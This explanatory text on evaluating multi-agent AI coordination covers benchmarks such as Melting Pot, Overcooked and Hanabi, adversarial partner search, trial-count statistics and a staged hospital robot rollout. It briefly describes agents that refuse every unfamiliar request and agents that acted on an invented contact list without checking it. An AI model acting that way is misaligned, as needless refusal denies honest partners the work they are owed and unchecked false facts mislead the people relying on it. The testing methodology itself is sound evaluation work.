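A developer can also test an agent with partners that someone else designed and that it has never trained with. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built about 85 such tests in 21 simulated worlds for two to sixteen players. The agents under test are called the focal population, and the held-out agents are called the background population. Developers may train their agents in these worlds without limit, but not with the background agents.

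The main score counts only the focal agents. If $F$ is the set of $m$ focal agents and $R_i$ is the total reward of agent $i$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in F}\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

In some tests the focal agents are the majority and must cope with a few newcomers. In others they are the minority and must learn the customs of an established group. A third kind of test uses only copies of one focal agent. Leibo and colleagues explain the need for all three with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and can't know whether its cars will be rare or make up most of the traffic.

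The researchers created the background agents by rewarding them for particular events and sometimes joining the resulting behaviors with short hand-written rules. In a game where players must clean a river so that berries will grow, one background agent cleans only while others are cleaning.

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning methods, each with a selfish version that maximized an agent's own reward and a prosocial version that maximized the group's. One world was a stag hunt, where players gain most by taking a risk together but lose out if they take it alone. Two of the prosocial methods did about as well there in training as their selfish versions, but in the tests they scored closer to a random agent. They had learned only to cooperate, so background agents that didn't cooperate could exploit them. But in the river game, only the prosocial methods learned to do significantly better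 than random.

The researchers also measured the background agents' rewards, which were usually higher when the visitors were prosocial. This measure can detect interference that the focal score misses, as when an agent does its own job perfectly but ruins everyone else's.

Melting Pot scores agents relative to the others compared in the same test, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so a high score may only mean that the others did badly. The background agents also cover only the behavior their designers thought of. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* points out that a population of test partners can be diverse and held out of training without resembling the partners an agent will meet.

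### Hand-written edge cases

Software engineers routinely test programs on unusual inputs for which they know the right output. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) did the same for agents trained to play the cooking game Overcooked. They wrote ten kinds of test and ran each from several starting positions, because small details such as the location of a plate can change what a trained agent does. To check that the tests could be passed, they tried them on a hand-designed planning program.

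| What is unusual | Example | Correct response | Planner's score on all tests of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state of the kitchen | A finished soup is standing on a counter | Deliver it | 86% |
| The partner, in a way visible at once | The agent is blocking a partner's path | Move out of the way | 95% |
| The partner, in a way visible only over time | The partner never moves | Take over its tasks | 75% |

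No trained agent scored above 65%. The planner reached 75% on the last type of test even though it keeps almost no record of the past, so some of those tests evidently don't require an agent to remember its partner's behavior.

Knott and colleagues also measured each agent's average reward with 20 simulated partners, which often disagreed with its test scores. When agents began their training games from positions that had come up in human play, their test scores rose, but their average reward stayed the same or fell. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, make the same point with two negotiators who would look equal in a table of results because they win the same discount, although one persuades and the other threatens.

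Edge-case tests are good at exposing poor state coverage, such as the cook that freezes when there are plates on the counters, but much worse at exposing incompatible conventions. Knott and colleagues discarded any situation in which the correct behavior was ambiguous, and those are the situations where conventions matter, as when a robot could pass another on either side.

### Searching for the most damaging partner

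A developer can have a program search for the partner with which an agent does worst, instead of inventing difficult partners by hand. This is fairly simple when the agents are opponents. Atif and colleagues did this by training new prey against frozen predators.

In cooperative tasks, the search tends to find partners that sabotage the task. Knott and colleagues note that a partner in Overcooked could stand at the delivery counter and reduce any agent's score to zero. Researchers could forbid such behavior, but the restricted partner might no longer resemble a real one.

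One solution is to search for the largest avoidable loss. Write $J(a,q)$ for the reward that agent $a$ earns with partner $q$, and $b_q$ for the agent that does best with that partner. The search looks for the partner that maximizes

$$J(b_q,q) - J(a,q)$$

A partner that blocks the counter causes an avoidable loss of 0, because even the best agent earns nothing with it. If the best agent earns 200 with a partner that always keeps to the left, and the agent under test earns 20, the avoidable loss is 180 and the search has found a real weakness.

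The measure can still pick out absurd partners, such as one that cooperates only after seeing a secret sequence of moves that $b_q$ learned in training but no stranger could guess. A person therefore has to judge whether a real partner might behave like the one the search found. The search also doesn't measure how often such a partner will turn up. Loftin and Oliehoek's proof gives reason to expect that almost any agent has some damaging partner, so finding one is weak evidence that the agent is unfit for use.

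### Choosing representative partners

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, tried to make the choice of partners more systematic. Their procedure has five steps:

1. List events that distinguish one style of play from another, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup.
2. Give each candidate partner its own bonuses or penalties for a few of these events, on top of the game's ordinary reward. The ordinary reward discourages sabotage.
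3. Train each candidate alongside a second agent that earns only the ordinary reward. The second agent becomes an approximate best response to that candidate.
4. Select the candidates whose best responses differ most from one another.
5. Add less skilled versions of the selected partners, saved earlier in training.

Step 4 compares best responses because two partners can look different and still require the same behavior from a teammate. Wang and colleagues describe each best response by a list of numbers, which count how often each event happened. They multiply these lists together in pairs to make a table of similarities, and they look for the set of partners whose table has the largest determinant. If two best responses have the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1), the determinant is

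$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1$$

If both partners have the list (1, 0), all four entries are 1 and the determinant is 0, so the second partner adds nothing to the test.

An agent's score with a partner is the share of the achievable reward that it earns, $J(a,q)/J(b_q,q)$. Suppose an agent earns 60 out of a possible 80 with a clumsy partner, and 120 out of a possible 240 with a skilled one. Its scores are 0.75 and 0.5, so it adapted better to the clumsy partner even though it earned less with that partner.

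To check the evaluation method, Wang and colleagues had people play Overcooked with agents from five training methods and ranked the training methods by the results. They then ranked the same five using each of three sets of artificial partners. The table shows how closely each of these three rankings matched the one from human play, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Artificial partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
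|---|---|---|
| Chosen by ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Imitations of people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

This is encouraging, but with only five methods, swapping two neighbors in the ranking lowers the match from 1 to 0.90. In these kitchens, every set of partners, even a poorly chosen one, ranked ordinary self-play last, as people did, so the better choice of partners mattered only for ranking the other four methods.

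Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a designer has to choose the events by hand and is unlikely to think of everything that matters. Their scoring is also a problem for safety testing because it discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. With 20 partners, the five worst results would be left out of the average. They recommend publishing the spread of scores as well, but a safety tester would also want the worst individual results.

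### Trials of the whole system

Some failures appear only when all the agents are running together. Two robots may pass each other easily in a corridor until a third blocks the space they need. Other failures take time to appear, as with the energy reserve that shrank by less than 2 kWh in its first round and was empty by the tenth.

In their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues advise organisations to test the assembled system in the configuration they plan to deploy. They recommend starting in a closed environment with few agents and a limited set of actions, then adding more of both as confidence grows. Testers should also introduce faults deliberately, for example by making one agent unavailable, delaying or corrupting its messages, or having two tools return contradictory results. They should then record whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers.

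A trial like this could expose the kind of failure seen in Open RAN apps that each stayed within a power limit when run alone but exceeded it when run together. Testers could also give one agent a false fact to see whether the others check it. The agents that spent days on an invented contact list did not check whether it was real.

Whole-system trials are less suited to finding rare failures, because each run is expensive and the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. The number of possible situations also grows very quickly with the number of agents. Reid and colleagues say that current methods rely on simplified simulations, which leaves a wide gap between what developers test and what happens after release. Testers also may not be able to tell from a failed trial which agent was responsible, though they can replace one agent at a time and rerun the trial.

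### How well a score between runs predicts other scores

Hanabi is useful for comparing these tests because researchers have scored the same agents with several kinds of partner. One kind is a bot trained to imitate people, which Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) describe in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They first trained networks on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player human games from hanab.live. The two-player networks scored 0 in 11% to 18% of games with copies of themselves. The researchers then improved the networks through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the human style, and the finished bots scored 0 in at most 0.1% of games.

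*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* reports how well conventionally trained agents played with these bots and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows a written set of human conventions. "Independent PPO" here uses the usual small entropy bonus.

| Training method | With itself | With other runs | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
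| Independent PPO with a large entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

A developer who used the large entropy bonus and tested agents only with partners from other training runs would have seen a score of 24.43 out of 25 and almost no loss from changing partners. The test would have missed a drop of nearly 13 points with the bots trained on human games and of 20 points with the Will-Hanabi bot. The high score showed that separate runs had learned the same way of playing, but other players don't necessarily play that way.

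The score between runs would also have been a bad way to choose a method. The large entropy bonus ranked first of the four methods on that score, but last when scored with bots trained on human games. Adding the bonus raised the score between runs by almost 9 points and lowered the score with these bots by 2.

Both kinds of bot can score well with a suitable partner, so weak partners don't explain the drop. The bots score 23.80 and 21.05 with themselves, and the best hybrid networks, which learned partly from a coding agent's program, scored 21.75 and 21.97 with them. The agent with the large entropy bonus scored about 54% as much as the hybrids with the first kind of bot and 20% as much with the second. The comparison is a little unfair to that agent, because the coding agent had received a description of the human conventions.

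The bots also have limits as a test. In two-player games, the ones trained on human games predicted a person's next move correctly 63% of the time and gave hints about as often as people did, but Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested them in play with people. Their training games all came from one community, whose members follow the H-group conventions to varying degrees. A low score with the bots is therefore evidence that an agent would have trouble with players like these, but weaker evidence that it would have trouble with beginners.

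Average scores in Hanabi can also hide the difference between an agent that usually does well but sometimes fails completely and one that is always mediocre, and the two need different repairs. In tests by Dizdarević and colleagues, an agent trained by other-play averaged 13.91 with the two-player bots, but its median score was 19. If every game had ended with either 19 points or 0, about 27% of them would have been zeros.

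Small diagnostic games such as Cat and Dog, like cross-play between training runs, can expose coordination failures but can't rule them out. Hayler and colleagues regard success in such games as necessary but not sufficient for coordination in the real world.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose 20 different systems share an environment. The number of different pairs is

$$\frac{20 \times 19}{2} = 190$$

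and the number of different groups of three is

$$\frac{20 \times 19 \times 18}{3 \times 2} = 1{,}140$$

These figures leave out groups with two copies of the same system. They also count each group once, although a group may need separate tests on a wide road, on a narrow road and in the rain.

Now suppose that one pair fails once in every 10,000 encounters. If $p$ is the chance of failure in one encounter, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ independent trials is

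$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A run of 1,000 trials would have less than a 10% chance of catching it. Running 30,000 trials on each of the 190 pairs takes 5.7 million trials, and doing the same for every group of three takes another 34.2 million.

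By the same formula, a tester who sees no failures in $n$ trials can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 1,000 such trials, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000.

These figures hold only if the trials differ from one another. Two frozen agents that always respond the same way will repeat the same game from the same starting position, so 30,000 runs give no more information than one. The mix of situations in the trials should also match the mix the agents will encounter once deployed.

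Edge-case tests can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to find a failure. Suppose the agents fail only when a third vehicle has parked in a certain spot, which happens in 1 encounter in 5,000, and that they then fail half the time. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but a tester who places the vehicle there needs only five trials for a 97% chance of seeing the failure. This works only if someone suspects that parked vehicles matter.

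Whenever a developer updates one of the 20 systems, the old results no longer cover the 19 pairs and 171 groups of three that include it. If each system changes once a month and its developer retests all its pairs, the 20 developers will run 380 pair tests a month. They can save effort by first replaying recorded situations to see where the new version acts differently, but if an update changes only rare decisions, a small sample may show no difference.

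### Testing without sharing the agents

Competing companies are unlikely to hand over their agents, but Dizdarević and colleagues' challenge shows one way to test agents together without doing so. The researchers keep the bots on their own computers and let other people's agents play with them through an online interface, which shows only what a player in that seat would see. Each entrant registers the experiment in advance and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games, and the results go on a public leaderboard. Entrants can train on 3,079 human games that the researchers released, but they can't keep adjusting an agent to suit the hidden bots.

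Two companies could each host its own agent this way, or give both agents to a neutral tester. A single run wouldn't be enough, because 1,000 games are too few to find rare failures and the agents would need testing again after each update. But more games would also reveal more to a competitor. A company that learned that a rival's car always gives way could train its own cars to exploit this.

Whoever controls the shared environment, such as a mobile network operator or a state that licenses robotaxis, is often best placed to require joint tests. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations sharing a platform agree to mandatory joint testing in a common environment, with results that all of them can see.

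When no such environment exists, or the partners are unknown, Reid and colleagues suggest simulating a range of plausible partners, possibly including copies of the organisation's own agent. They rate this below joint testing because the results depend on the organisation's guesses about the other agents. For agents on the open internet, they advise assuming that any partner may be hostile and having testers play that role. This is sensible for security but tests coordination poorly, because an agent that refuses every unfamiliar request would pass even though it would be useless to an honest partner.

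### Staged release and monitoring

A gradual release exposes an agent to real partners, including ones that nobody thought to simulate. However, the first failure then affects a real car or customer, so gradual release works better alongside earlier tests than in place of them.

A small release can also miss failures that would appear in a large one. If a company's cars make up 1% of the traffic and meet other cars at random, about 1% of their encounters are with each other. If they make up half the traffic, about half of their encounters are. A rule that makes a car wait for the other to move might cause no trouble at 1% of the traffic and frequent standoffs at half. The company can test encounters between its own cars before release because it owns all the agents involved.

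Partners may also adapt to the newcomer. People who played Overcooked with agents learned to step out of their way, and learning agents may do the same for a newcomer or learn to exploit it. A trial that ends before partners adapt would miss both effects.

Monitoring works only if someone can see both sides of an encounter. Each company's records show only its own agent's decisions, so after a standoff, each company may think the other's agent refused to move. Reid and colleagues recommend shared identities for agents, records that participants can't secretly alter, and incident reports for everyone on the platform. They also recommend monitoring the whole population of agents and automatically slowing or pausing activity when it becomes unstable, as stock exchanges do. In markets, a required delay before each transaction would give people more time to step in.

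An automatic pause can also do damage, so the test has to include the safe response. Stopping a pricing program for an hour is usually harmless, but stopping every robotaxi where it is would block the streets.

### A test plan for one new agent

Suppose a company wants to introduce a delivery robot in a hospital where robots from four other companies already share the corridors and elevators, carrying meals, linen, medicine and waste. The numbers below are illustrative.

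1. **Define failure before testing.** The hospital counts any contact between robots, any standoff longer than a minute, and any delivery by another company's robot that arrives more than five minutes late because of the newcomer. The last item is there to catch interference.
2. **Test copies and separate runs.** The company trains its robot five times, varying the seeds and the network design, which gives ten pairs of strangers. If copies pass each other smoothly and strangers collide, training has probably left some choice to chance, such as which side to pass on. The company can fix that choice to match the hospital's traffic rules.
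3. **Write edge cases.** Staff list situations with an obvious right response, such as a robot with a dead battery outside an elevator or a cart left across a doorway. The company runs each one from 50 different starting positions. This gives a 95% chance of catching a fault that appears in at least 6% of them.
4. **Build varied partners.** The company trains simulated robots that keep left, keep right, always give way or rarely do, along with a best response to each. It then compares its own robot with those best responses and examines the worst result as well as the average. An automatic search for avoidable losses may suggest partners that nobody had considered.
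5. **Test with the real software.** The hospital asks each of the four companies to host its robot's program behind an interface. The newcomer can form four pairs and six groups of three with robots from different companies. At 30,000 varied encounters each, these ten groups require 300,000 simulated encounters, or about 83 hours on one computer at a second per encounter. If a company refuses, the hospital can have a simulated version built from recordings of its robots and keep the newcomer away from them at first.
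6. **Rehearse with everything running.** All five companies' robots work in a closed wing for several nights. Testers switch off an elevator, delay messages and park a robot in a corridor. They also trigger the automatic pause to check that the robots stop where they don't block beds.
7. **Release in stages.** One new robot starts on one floor, where it has about 200 encounters a day. After 15 days without a failure, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take that robot 150 days, or ten robots about 15 days. Two standoffs within an hour send the new robots to their charging bays until someone has looked at the records.
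8. **Repeat after updates.** If one of the other companies changes its software, the newcomer repeats the tests for one pair and three groups of three, which takes about 33 hours of computing. If the newcomer itself changes, it repeats all ten. In either case, the count of trouble-free encounters in the corridors starts again from zero for the robots affected.
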